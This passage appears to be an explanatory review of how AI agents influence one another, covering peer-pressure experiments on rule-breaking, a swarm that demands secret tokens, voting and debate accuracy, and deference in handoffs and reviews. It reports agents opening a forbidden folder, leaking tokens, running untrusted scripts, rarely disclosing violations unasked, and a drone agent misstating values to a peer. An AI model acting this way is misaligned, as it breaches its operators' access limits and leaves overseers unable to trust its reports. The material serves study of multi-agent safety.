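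Before each step, the agent read a shared board with updates from its teammates. The researchers adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule in roughly half the runs, which meant the teammates could raise or lower that rate. They repeated each condition hundreds of times and counted the runs in which the agent opened the folder.

In some conditions, the teammates openly argued for breaking the rule. In others, they first agreed to obey it, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reason and did not ask the agent to do the same.

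| Series | What the teammates did | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and single reversal | Baseline | 33% |
| | Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% |
| | Argued that a brief look cost less than the blocked work | 9% |
| | Asked the agent to return an earlier favour | 17% |
| | One teammate reversed | 48% |
| Main experiment | No teammate reversed | 44% |
| | Four reversed | 74% |
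| | Eight reversed | 98% |

The two baselines differ by 11 percentage points, so results are comparable only within the same series. One reversal raised violations by 15 points and eight reversals raised them by 54, while every form of open persuasion lowered them. When a teammate told the agent it was choosing the worse option, the agent replied that the rule was "categorical". The arguments may have reminded the agent of the rule or made the pressure easy to recognise.

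Open pressure may be more effective when it comes from a superior. In Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a lead agent refused to accept an access restriction as an excuse, and the agent working under it then bypassed the restriction.

Laurmaa's results don't show why the reversals worked. Each one added a teammate who broke the rule, removed one who had promised to obey it, and showed someone changing their mind. These changes could have separate effects, as they did with dissenters in the experiments on factual questions. Laurmaa reports no condition in which teammates quietly opened the folder without having first agreed to the rule. In the closest one, the first persuasion condition, the teammates claimed that several of them had already read the file, and violations fell. Hearing that others had broken the rule was therefore not enough to raise violations when it came with an attempt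 to persuade.

In a follow-up, messages from agents that had really broken the rule had as much influence as the scripted ones. One agent's violation could therefore encourage the next, much as early choices influenced later ones in the song experiment. Laurmaa does not report a test with a full team of live agents.

Check Point sells software for controlling AI agents, and Laurmaa's article ends by promoting it. The company tested only one model, which the article does not name. @IT, a Japanese technology site, therefore cautions against expecting the 98% figure in other models or workplaces. The experiment also began with an agent that was close to undecided about opening the folder. An agent that almost never opened it when acting alone might be much harder to influence.

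### A swarm that demands a secret

AE Studio, a software company that also researches AI safety, tested how AI agents respond when peers offer them something in return for breaking a rule. *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, an article from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports the results. Agents running on nine models had to fix a bug in a pricing service. Each had a private access token, similar to a password, and explicit instructions to keep it secret.

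The agents could seek help on a forum run by a swarm of 24 other AI agents. The swarm would help only if an agent posted its token and ran an installation script from an untrusted source. In 181 trials with the swarm, the agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. With an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%.

The difference may come from the demand itself rather than the number of agents in the swarm, since HeadTopics does not report that the ordinary forum demanded the token or asked anyone to run a script. A single agent offering the same bargain would be a better comparison. The experiment also tests a response to a request, whereas Check Point's teammates influenced the agent by what they did.

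The request succeeded here even though open persuasion failed in the folder experiment. One likely reason is that the swarm offered help the agent could get only by complying, while Check Point's teammates had no file to give it. The models also differed. GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request in 50 trials, and most of the leaked tokens came from two open-weight models, DeepSeek and GLM-5.3. The providers' content filters cut short the trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so those two have no complete results.

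Pressure from outside the swarm also made agents more likely to run the script. They ran it in 34% of trials when the researchers told them that another agent would replace them if they failed, compared with 19% without that threat. In another 49 runs, the researchers did not mention the forum. Agents still opened it in 80% of these runs and signed up in 59%, but only three posted the token and five ran the script.

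### Influence that agents do not report

In the folder experiment, the agent broke the rule more than 400 times after at least one teammate had reversed. It never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason. In about 90% of these cases it opened the file without explanation, and in the rest it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted.

No single run can prove that the teammates were responsible for a violation, because the agent sometimes broke the rule without any reversals. If the 44% baseline also applies to the runs with eight reversals, nearly half of the violations in those runs would probably have happened anyway. The influence shows up only when the conditions are compared, so an investigator with only the agent's account of one violation would see no sign of it.

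This seems to contrast with the Hugging Face incident, where at least one agent mentioned its peers. Laurmaa calls that line a message to other agents, but METR presents it as part of the agent's reasoning. Reasoning is a different kind of record from an explanation written for others, and agents may mention influences in one that they omit from the other. METR also selected the line from an enormous number of transcripts because it was unusually clear. In the same transcripts, peers may have influenced many decisions without the agents mentioning it.

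Agents in the AE Studio trials rarely lied about their violations, but most didn't mention them until asked. Of the 43 agents that posted the token, eight reported it unasked, and all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 reported it unasked, and 109 admitted it when asked. These totals are too large for the 181 trials alone, so they must include agents from the other tests.

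Asking a model why it did something may work less well than asking what it did. Weng and colleagues questioned two models that had conformed to a group, and one almost never acknowledged the group's influence. A model may omit such an influence without trying to hide it, because it may have no reliable access to what changed its output.

### Imitation, doubts about the rule and impossible tasks

An agent that sees its peers break a rule may infer that the rule no longer applies. A teammate who had agreed to obey it and then opened the folder might have learned that the restriction had been lifted. Laurmaa suggests this reading, and the few explanations the agent gave support it, since they all cited the message about the lifted restriction. The result for open persuasion is harder to explain this way, because the agent broke the rule less often when teammates told it directly and insistently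 that the restriction had been lifted.

Both results make sense if the agent judged the claim by its source. Someone who wants the agent to break a rule has a motive to say it has lapsed, but the reversing teammates asked for nothing. The models in the audit experiment likewise gave less weight to a challenger with a stake in the outcome. Even so, the teammates' behavior would be weak evidence that the rule had lapsed, because they had no stated authority over the folder. The agent could also have asked whether the rule still applied.

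Simple imitation would explain why the agent usually gave no reason for breaking the rule, and it would fit with models' tendency to follow a majority even when choosing between meaningless letters. But imitation alone does not explain why violations fell when teammates claimed to have read the file and urged the agent to read it too. Imitation could still have played a part there if the urging cancelled the effect of the teammates' example.

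Later reversals seem to have had more effect than earlier ones, perhaps because they turned the rule-breakers into a majority. The odds of a violation were about 0.8 (0.44/0.56) with no reversals, 2.8 with four and 49 with eight, so the first four multiplied the odds by about 3.6 and the next four by about 17. If each reversal counted equally as independent evidence, the two factors should be similar. The second factor is uncertain because a rate near 100% is hard to measure precisely, but it would still be about 8 if the true rate were 96%. This is only a rough test, since the rate of violations does not directly measure what the agent believes about the rule.

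In the Hugging Face incident, many of the agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, so they did not generally think the rule had lapsed. They may still have taken their peers' behaviour as a sign that nobody would enforce the limits. OpenAI's later tests suggest that the surrounding instructions strongly affect whether models break such limits. In preliminary experiments, models attacked systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often when they ran with a commercial product's instructions and software.

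The pressure of an impossible task probably explains why the agent in the folder experiment broke the rule in 33% to 44% of runs without any reversals. It cannot explain the differences between conditions, since the agent needed the forbidden file in all of them. The same pressure also helps explain which agents used the message board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use it when their tasks were harder and when they had more room to reason, which gave them longer to look for another way.

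An impossible task and a bad example therefore both seem to contribute to rule-breaking. The task gives the agent a reason to break the rule, and its peers' behaviour can then determine whether it does. Check Point's design could test this with two further conditions. In one, a permitted copy of the file would be available, so the agent would see its teammates reverse but would not need to follow them. In the other, the agent's manager would confirm after the reversals that the folder was still off limits. If violations fell back to the baseline in this second condition, the agent had probably inferred that the rule no longer applied, but if they stayed near 98%, imitation would be the better explanation.

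## Voting and debate among agents that influence each other

Developers often run several agents on the same problem and combine their answers, expecting some agents to make up for the mistakes of others. Influence between agents can undo this benefit, because an agent that copies another also copies its errors.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed why it can work. If each voter is right with a probability $p$ above one half, and the voters err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For an odd number $N$ of voters and two options, the majority is right with probability

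$$P = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

With five agents that are each right 80% of the time, this gives 94.2%.

Now suppose that each of the other four agents copies the first one half the time and otherwise answers independently. Every agent is still right 80% of the time. If the first agent is right, each of the others is right with probability 0.9, and the majority is right 99.6% of the time. If the first agent is wrong, that probability falls to 0.4. At least three of the other four must then be right, which happens 17.9% of the time. Altogether, the majority is right in

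$$0.8 \times 0.996 + 0.2 \times 0.179 \approx 83.3\%$$

of cases, so copying half the time removes more than three-quarters of the benefit of voting. If the four always copy, the group is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

### Shared errors before any discussion

Agents can make the same mistakes without communicating, because developers train their models on similar text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate across models, and more strongly when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or use the same base architecture.

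A vote among models that tend to make the same mistakes can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

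Asking one model repeatedly has a similar limit. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the vote approaches whichever answer the model gives most often, so its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is correct. Suppose a model faces two-option questions and is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of them and 20% of the time on the rest. A single answer is right 60% of the time. Adding votes brings accuracy closer to 80% but never above it, because on the remaining fifth of the questions more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win.

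Discussion is a separate source of dependence. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured agreement among copies of Qwen2.5-7B before and after they saw each other's answers, on a scale where 1 means all the agents agree. On difficult multiple-choice questions, agreement was about 0.97 before discussion. On maths problems that required a number, it rose from 0.51 to 0.78 after discussion. Preventing discussion would therefore have kept the agents more independent on the maths problems but made little difference on the multiple-choice questions.

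### The effective number of agents

Statisticians express this loss of independence as an effective number:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. The average of $N$ correlated votes varies as much as the average of $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent votes. In the case above, where four agents each copy the first agent half the time, the average correlation is 0.35, so the five agents are worth about 2.1 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a panel of nine AI judges at about 2.2 independent votes.

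If the correlation stays the same as the group grows, the effective number of agents cannot exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand agents are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones.

Bertalanič and Fortuna let the correlation change with group size, as $\rho_N = cN^{-b}$. (The exponent is β in their paper, a letter already taken by the majority force.) The share of agents that count as independent is then

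$$\frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N} = \frac{1}{1 + c\,(N-1)\,N^{-b}}$$

The effective number levels off at $1/c$ if $b$ is 0, keeps growing but more slowly than the group if $b$ is between 0 and 1, and grows in proportion to the group if $b$ is 1 or more. This pattern is named after Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that each person contributes less as a team gets larger.

They tested teams of up to 30 agents under three conditions. Each agent saw its peers' answers in the debate condition, only its own earlier answer in the self-correction condition, and answers to unrelated questions in the placebo condition. The table shows the effective number their fitted formula gives for 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B.

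| Condition | Maths problems | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers, no revision | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Self-correction | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Unrelated answers | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| Debate | 1.8 | 1.2 |

These figures measure answer variety, so agreement on the right answer lowers them too. On the maths problems, accuracy rose from 10% for one agent to between 26% and 28% for teams, and self-correction and debate were within two percentage points of each other. Debate therefore reduced variety without much effect on accuracy. Since unrelated messages produced about as much variety as self-correction, Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the usual gain from "debate" to the chance to answer again.

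Developers can use the formula to avoid some testing of large teams. Parameters fitted on teams of two, three and five agents predicted the results for teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5–12%, depending on the model family. Mixing three model families raised the ceiling on the maths problems from 1.8 to 2.9 effective agents but did not remove it, so the formula predicts little benefit from making even a mixed team very large.

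### How a debate works

Multi-agent debate has a simple standard form:

1. Each agent answers the question without seeing the others.
2. Each agent receives the question again, together with the answers and reasoning of its peers, and keeps or changes its answer.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds, always reading the latest replies.
4. A program takes a majority vote of the final answers.

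Yilun Du and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They reported gains for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies, according to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026). But *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) says they compared debate with a single model reasoning step by step. Three agents that debate for two rounds produce six answers, so they might beat a single answer just by having more attempts. Self-consistency, which takes a vote among independent answers, has the same advantage without any discussion.

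### Debate compared with a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of voting from that of debate by holding a vote before the agents saw one another's answers. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judgements about which of two replies is better. The table shows average accuracy when every agent saw all the others' answers.

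| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate made the result worse for both models, although it used more computation. Much of Qwen's loss came from arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 99% in the first vote to 76% in the vote after two rounds of debate. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen's average barely changed after two rounds (from 73.2% to 73.4%), while Llama's still fell from 69.7% to 67.2%.

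Ferreira and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 23 open-weight models. They tested a three-round debate among three agents, which takes nine answers, against a vote among nine independent answers from the same model.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
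| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Only the difference on common sense was statistically significant. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), mostly because agents had to read one another's replies. In a separate test with mixed teams, almost all the benefit came from the first exchange, and accuracy stayed flat from the second round to the fifth.

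For five models in the comparison that write long reasoning, the debate transcript filled the space available for text, and agents returned empty answers that counted as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate scored 1.84 points below voting, but the gap fell to 0.06 once the researchers allowed more space. Some reported failures of debate may therefore come from this limit rather than from how agents influence one another.

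Not all the evidence favours voting. Wunderlich and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 difficult questions and compared the methods by estimated computing time. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time, the best vote 68.7% and the best debate 70.0%. A third method, mixture-of-agents, reached 71.4%. It has several models answer, passes their answers to a further layer of models to improve, and ends with one model that writes the final answer. (The next section deals with agents that decide after reading others.)

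Debate's lead over voting is small for a test of that size, and each figure is the best of several settings tried on the same questions. The result for mixture-of-agents is stronger, but it did not hold for a smaller model. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from the same benchmark, and mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below a vote that used equal compute. The ability to combine conflicting answers may depend on the model, though the two tests also measured compute differently.

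Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies. Groups had beaten a single answer in 123 of the comparisons that also included a vote among repeated answers, but in 53 of those 123 they did no better than the vote. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these counts don't show how often debate helps across the field. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate did slightly better than voting on average, because its many gains and losses on individual questions mostly cancelled out.

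Debate can also make agreement a poor sign of accuracy. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test, five debating agents scored about the same as a vote that used the same amount of compute (56.7% and 58.1%). But the debating agents were unanimously wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A system that accepts unanimous answers without checking them would therefore accept far more errors after a debate.

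### Why discussion often adds so little

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a model in which agents count answers. Suppose an agent's belief is equivalent to having seen six votes for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it is 60% confident in the right answer. If its five peers are also right 60% of the time, on average it will see three more votes for the right answer and two more for the wrong one. The total is then nine votes to six, which is still 60%. A particular debate may raise or lower the agent's confidence, but the expected confidence stays the same, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

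The agents' answers nevertheless become more alike over several rounds. If individual accuracy stays at 60% while their answers become more correlated, a later vote improves accuracy less than the first one did, as in the example of the copying agents.

Real agents do more than count their peers' answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a peer's reasoning had more influence than its bare answer, and agents were often already committed to changing their answer before they wrote any reasoning of their own. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing theory in which agents infer an underlying concept from one another's replies and discussion can, under certain conditions, improve on the first vote. Ferreira and colleagues also found that agents changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, so individual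 accuracy improved. Many of those corrections probably came from a minority adopting the answer of a correct majority, which would have won the vote anyway.

Whether a round of discussion raises individual accuracy depends on how accurate the agents already are. Let $u$ be the share of wrong answers that a round corrects and $v$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that, if both shares stay constant, discussion moves accuracy toward

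$$p^* = \frac{u}{u+v}$$

If a round of debate corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, the break-even accuracy $p^*$ is 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy rise to 66% after one round, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84%. The same rates can therefore help a weak team and harm a strong one. In practice these rates are unlikely to stay constant, because models respond to the number of peers that disagree with them.

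Some newer models rarely change their positions during debate. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three models, including GPT-5.6 versions and Qwen3.8-27B, debated 50 opinion questions. Models told to be friendly reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of their replies, compared with 9.5–19.3% for models told to be hostile. Yet the models' final choices matched their initial ones in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons, so objections in a debate transcript are not evidence that a model reconsidered. The questions had no correct answers, so this stability was not necessarily a fault.

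### When discussion can help

A vote cannot combine facts that different agents hold. Suppose one agent knows that a supplier is cheap, another that it delivers late, and a third that it has lost its licence. Each may vote sensibly on what it knows, but the group can consider all three facts only if the agents share them.

Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile because the evidence everyone shares points to the wrong option, while the private evidence points to the right one. People often fail at it. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that groups spent more time on what everyone already knew than on what only one member knew.

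Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of Llama 3.1 8B such a task, with four candidates to choose from. All five agents saw the same four criteria, which favoured a decoy. Each agent also saw two of six other criteria that favoured the right candidate.

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Random choice | 25.0% |
| Debate with unrelated messages | 24.8% |
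| Debate | 18.2% |
| Vote among 30 answers, each based on partial evidence | 1.0% |

Debate did worse than guessing, although it would have looked successful if compared only with the vote, which it beat by 17 points at almost the same cost. The agents seldom shared what they knew, and all five mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases. They also discouraged one another from abandoning the decoy. An agent whose four peers had also chosen the decoy abandoned it 4.4% of the time after reading their real messages, compared with 63% of the time after reading unrelated ones.

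These results come from one small model, and a model that shares evidence more readily could do much better. Agents can also fail to disclose their disagreement. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) studies this by having each agent record a private answer, publish an answer that may differ from it, and choose whether to share one of its documents.

Discussion may also have an advantage when agents have an outside check. For example, if agents writing code must run tests before they accept a change, the tests can stop a persuasive but wrong suggestion. In the formula above, $v$ then approaches zero and $p^*$ approaches 100%. In an exploratory test with 80 programming tasks, checked debate scored 8.7 points higher than debate with unrelated messages, but the margin of error included zero.

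Teams benefited from having agents that run on different models, but discussion added nothing to that benefit. Ferreira and colleagues found that a vote among nine answers from a mix of models was 1.04 points more accurate than a debate among the same mix, on average across 80 teams. In debate, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of their wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models, which may be because different models' errors overlap less.

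### Loss of variety in idea generation

When a group of agents looks for ideas, agreeing early removes much of the benefit of using a group. If thirty agents all produce versions of the same proposal, they are little more useful than one agent, even if the proposal is good.

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied this in open-ended tasks. Stronger models produced better individual ideas, but each further idea added less variety. Groups shaped by an authority produced a narrower range of ideas than groups of mainly junior members, which fits the influence of senior auditors in the earlier experiment. Adding agents brought diminishing returns, and groups converged too soon when their agents communicated densely. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety mainly to how the agents interact, not to a lack of ability in the models.

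One obvious remedy, giving each agent a different personality, reduces accuracy, at least on questions with right answers. In debates run by Ferreira and colleagues, three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points in school mathematics and 7.3 in common sense. Teams with very different personas lost less accuracy but still scored below teams with no personas. Varying the randomness of the agents' replies had no measurable effect on accuracy.

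## Deference in handoffs, reviews and final decisions

Many systems give their agents different jobs instead of putting their answers to a vote. One agent drafts, another checks and a third decides what the user will see. These systems depend on *deference*, in which an agent accepts another's output instead of using its own judgement or doing its own check. Deference saves work and is often right, but it can also let an error through several agents that could have stopped it.

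### Errors in a chain of handoffs

In a chain, each agent after the first sees only its predecessor's output. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a chain of three agents that turned a technical report on a product into an advertisement. An "R&D engineer" interpreted the report, an "advertising designer" drafted copy from that interpretation, and a "product manager" polished the draft. GPT-5 compared the advertisement with the report and scored the distortion from 1 (fully accurate) to 10 (invented claims).

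The researchers ran the chain three times for each of five products, and the average scores ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. A score of 4 to 6 means the advertisement left out important limits, for example by calling a product "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only in a pool. A score of 7 or 8 means a severe inaccuracy, such as promising every customer a battery life measured only in a laboratory. Of the 61 distortions the researchers classified, 32 were omissions, 24 exaggerations, 3 misrepresentations and 2 fabrications.

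Omissions are especially hard for later agents to repair because nothing in a draft shows that, for example, a sentence about pool water is missing. An invented claim may at least look implausible.

The experiment does not show how much of the distortion came from the handoffs. It had no comparison with a single agent writing the advertisement directly from the report, and advertising copy tends to exaggerate anyway. The prompts also contained no instruction to preserve the facts.

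An agent may also have a reason to distort what it passes on. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, a coordinator chose grid cells for two simulated drones to explore. Only the first drone knew what each cell was worth, and it had to pass the values on to the second, which had no way to check them. The first drone's instructions were to maximise the team's score first and its own score second. It misstated 72 of 128 values (56%), with false reports in all eight runs. In one round, it described a cell worth 2 points as worth 0 and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. The second drone chose the inflated cell, and the first took the better one.

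### How much each stage has to catch

A simple calculation shows how errors build up. Suppose that each stage spoils 5% of the correct work it receives and repairs a share $c$ of the errors. If a share $x$ of the work is faulty when it reaches a stage, the share that is faulty afterwards is

$$x' = (1-c)\,x + 0.05\,(1-x)$$

The table shows the share of faulty work in a chain that starts from correct material.

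| Errors caught at each stage | After 1 stage | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 14.3% | 22.6% | 40.1% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 11.6% | 15.3% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Without any checking, errors accumulate until almost all the work is faulty. If each stage catches half of them, the error rate stays below 10% however long the chain is. If each stage catches a fraction $c$ of them, the rate levels off at $0.05/(0.05+c)$, by the same reasoning as the break-even accuracy in debate. Even perfect checking leaves an error rate of nearly 5%, because no later agent checks the last stage's mistakes.

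In practice, $c$ depends on the kind of error. Agents that cannot see the source will catch very few omissions, so omissions accumulate roughly as in the first row even if the agents catch most implausible claims. $c$ may also fall along the chain, because a mistake is harder to recognise once later agents have built on it. Reid and colleagues warn of cascading failures, in which a network of agents reinforces an error as well as passing it on.

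### Reviewers that approve a wrong plan

A reviewer helps most when it does not make the same mistakes as the author. Suppose an author gets 10% of tasks wrong and a reviewer catches 70% of those errors, leaving 3% of tasks wrong. If half of the errors come from mistaken beliefs that the reviewer shares, and it catches none of those but still catches 70% of the rest, 6.5% of tasks remain wrong. The second case is more realistic when both agents run on similar models, since such models tend to make the same mistakes.

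A reviewer can also fail because it trusts the author. Huang and colleagues tested this with five agents that prepared a treatment plan for a patient. The first added risk scores to the record, and the second applied clinical guidelines and recommended the correct plan, A. The third played a senior clinician who distrusts "paper data" and recommended the wrong plan, B. An auditor then checked the case, and a summariser issued the final plan.

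When the prompts for the auditor and the summariser did not present the third agent as an authority, both chose plan A in all ten runs. When the prompts described the third agent as highly experienced, both chose plan B, the wrong plan, in all ten runs, even though the prompts also warned that authorities may be wrong. The order of the messages cannot explain the difference, because the wrong advice came after the right advice in both conditions.

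This is a larger effect of status than in most of the audit experiment, where the engagement partner's influence varied from model to model. However, the runs used one scenario, so they show how consistently the cue worked there, not how often it would work elsewhere. The auditor was also told to check only for allergies, dosing errors and absolute reasons not to give a treatment. A plan can pass these checks and still be the wrong plan, but a user who sees "approved" may assume the auditor checked for more than that.

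### One decision-maker and five peers

In the third arrangement, one agent reads several opinions and gives the user a single answer. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a decision-maker with five peers. Each peer gave an answer and a reason, normally in one sentence. The researchers secretly instructed up to five of them to argue for the same wrong option, with invented evidence if necessary, while any others tried to answer correctly.

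The table shows how often the decision-maker was right on science, technology and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. In each row, the decision-maker and all the peers ran on the same model.

| Model | Alone | 0 wrong peers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 47.8% | 41.2% | 29.3% | 19.5% |
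| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 54.1% | 58.7% | 57.7% | 54.3% | 36.2% | 23.3% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42.2% | 42.5% | 42.8% | 40.8% | 26.5% | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5% | 36.5% | 35.5% | 32.5% | 25.5% | 20.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.3% | 38.2% | 37.8% | 34.2% | 20.3% | 10.3% | 0.5% |

Honest peers helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and one or two wrong peers did little harm to most models. Accuracy fell sharply once three peers were wrong, forming a majority. With five wrong peers, Gemma's accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% that random guessing would give, so it was adopting their answer and was not just confused.

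Even so, the decision-maker did better than a majority vote. When three of five peers named the same wrong option, a vote would always have been wrong, but GPT-4o still answered 41.2% of these questions correctly. A final agent that can work on the question itself provides some protection against a wrong majority.

The effect of a majority also depended on the kind of question. BBQ, a test of social bias, asks about people in short stories. In the ambiguous version, the story does not contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct, while in the other version it does. On ambiguous questions about gender, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy stayed above 93% with three wrong peers but fell to 7.4% with five. When the story gave the answer, accuracy fell earlier, from 83.4% with no wrong peers to 65.1% with two and 40.2% with three. In one such story, a witness reports that a man threw a bottle at a bartender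 who refused to serve him. Asked who started the fight, the decision-maker replied that nobody could tell, citing "the majority of the responses".

Adversarial peers swayed even a decision-maker that reasons before answering. Ko and colleagues tested o4-mini with adversarial peers that ran on GPT-4o. On ambiguous questions about race and ethnicity, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98.6% with two wrong peers to 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five. When the story settled the answer, its accuracy with five wrong peers was higher, at 71.7%.

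Part of this deference came from the instructions. The prompt called for the correct answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", and the system prompts instructed the decision-maker to combine all the agents' views. If all five peers agree, an agent that follows those instructions closely can hardly disagree with them. Each wrong peer also replaced an honest one, so the decision-maker lost support for the right answer as the opposition grew.

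### Whether capable peers are more persuasive

Ko and colleagues then changed the model behind the adversarial peers. The table shows the decision-maker's accuracy on all the MMLU-Pro questions when three peers argued for a wrong answer.

| Model behind the wrong peers | Qwen2.5 7B decides | Qwen2.5 14B decides |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.9% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 22.6% | 31.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 32.0% |
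| GPT-4o mini | 25.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o | 25.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25.8% | 31.5% |

Within the Qwen family, the larger model lowered accuracy more in both columns. Within the Gemma family, replacing three 4B peers with 12B ones lowered a 12B decision-maker's accuracy from 32.4% to 23.1%. Ko and colleagues conclude that more capable peers have more influence, but this pattern does not hold across families. GPT-4o lowered accuracy less than Gemma 3 12B and the larger Qwen model did, and hardly more than GPT-4o mini did. They suggest that peers from the decision-maker's own family are more persuasive, but that would not explain why Gemma persuaded Qwen.

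Laustsen and colleagues found no consistent advantage for larger models in pairs. The two studies partly agree, since the small Qwen model had little influence over the larger Qwen model in both. With only one wrong peer, as in a pair, replacing the 7B peer with the 14B one lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 1.2 points for the smaller decision-maker and 0.2 points for the larger. The peer's size mattered more when the smaller model had to choose a software tool, where the same change lowered its score by 6.1 points.

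The results for Gemma do conflict, because its small version was at least as influential as the large one in pairs. A difference in the tasks may explain this. In the pairs, each model defended a label it had chosen itself, often for a short and uncertain text. In Ko and colleagues' study, the peers had to make up a convincing case for an answer chosen for them, and a more capable model is probably better at this. So capability may matter more for deliberate deception than for honest disagreement, but no experiment has yet compared the two with the same models.

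### Longer and more rhetorical arguments

In a third test, a single wrong peer wrote an argument that ranged from one sentence to three paragraphs. For Qwen2.5 14B, a typical argument on BBQ grew from about 50 words to 250. When the story gave enough information to answer the question, the longer argument lowered the decision-maker's accuracy from 81.4% to 71.9% on gender and from 91.4% to 81.2% on race and ethnicity. Length made almost no difference on ambiguous questions. It also made almost none on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy fell by no more than 1.7 points in any subject group.

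The researchers compare this to the way people mistake talkativeness for competence. But three paragraphs also contain more claims than one sentence. When the story contains the answer to a question, a longer text has more room to raise doubts about what the story says. A test with padding that adds no new claims would separate the effect of length from the effect of the extra claims.

Rhetorical style had less consistent effects. Ko and colleagues told three peers that gave wrong answers to stress their expertise, present logic and evidence, or appeal to emotion. None of these styles made the peers better at misleading Qwen2.5 7B, which sometimes became more accurate. But stressing expertise or presenting logic and evidence lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy in every MMLU-Pro subject group. All three styles also lowered its accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions, by up to 7 points, but had no effect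 when the context made the answer clear.

The basic prompts already told wrong peers to be persuasive and allowed them to invent authorities, which may be why the added rhetoric changed so little.

### Older models and honest mistakes

These decision-makers are old models, and the newest, o4-mini, is from 2025. Current models may resist better, since the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models in the test moved only slightly toward implausible words.

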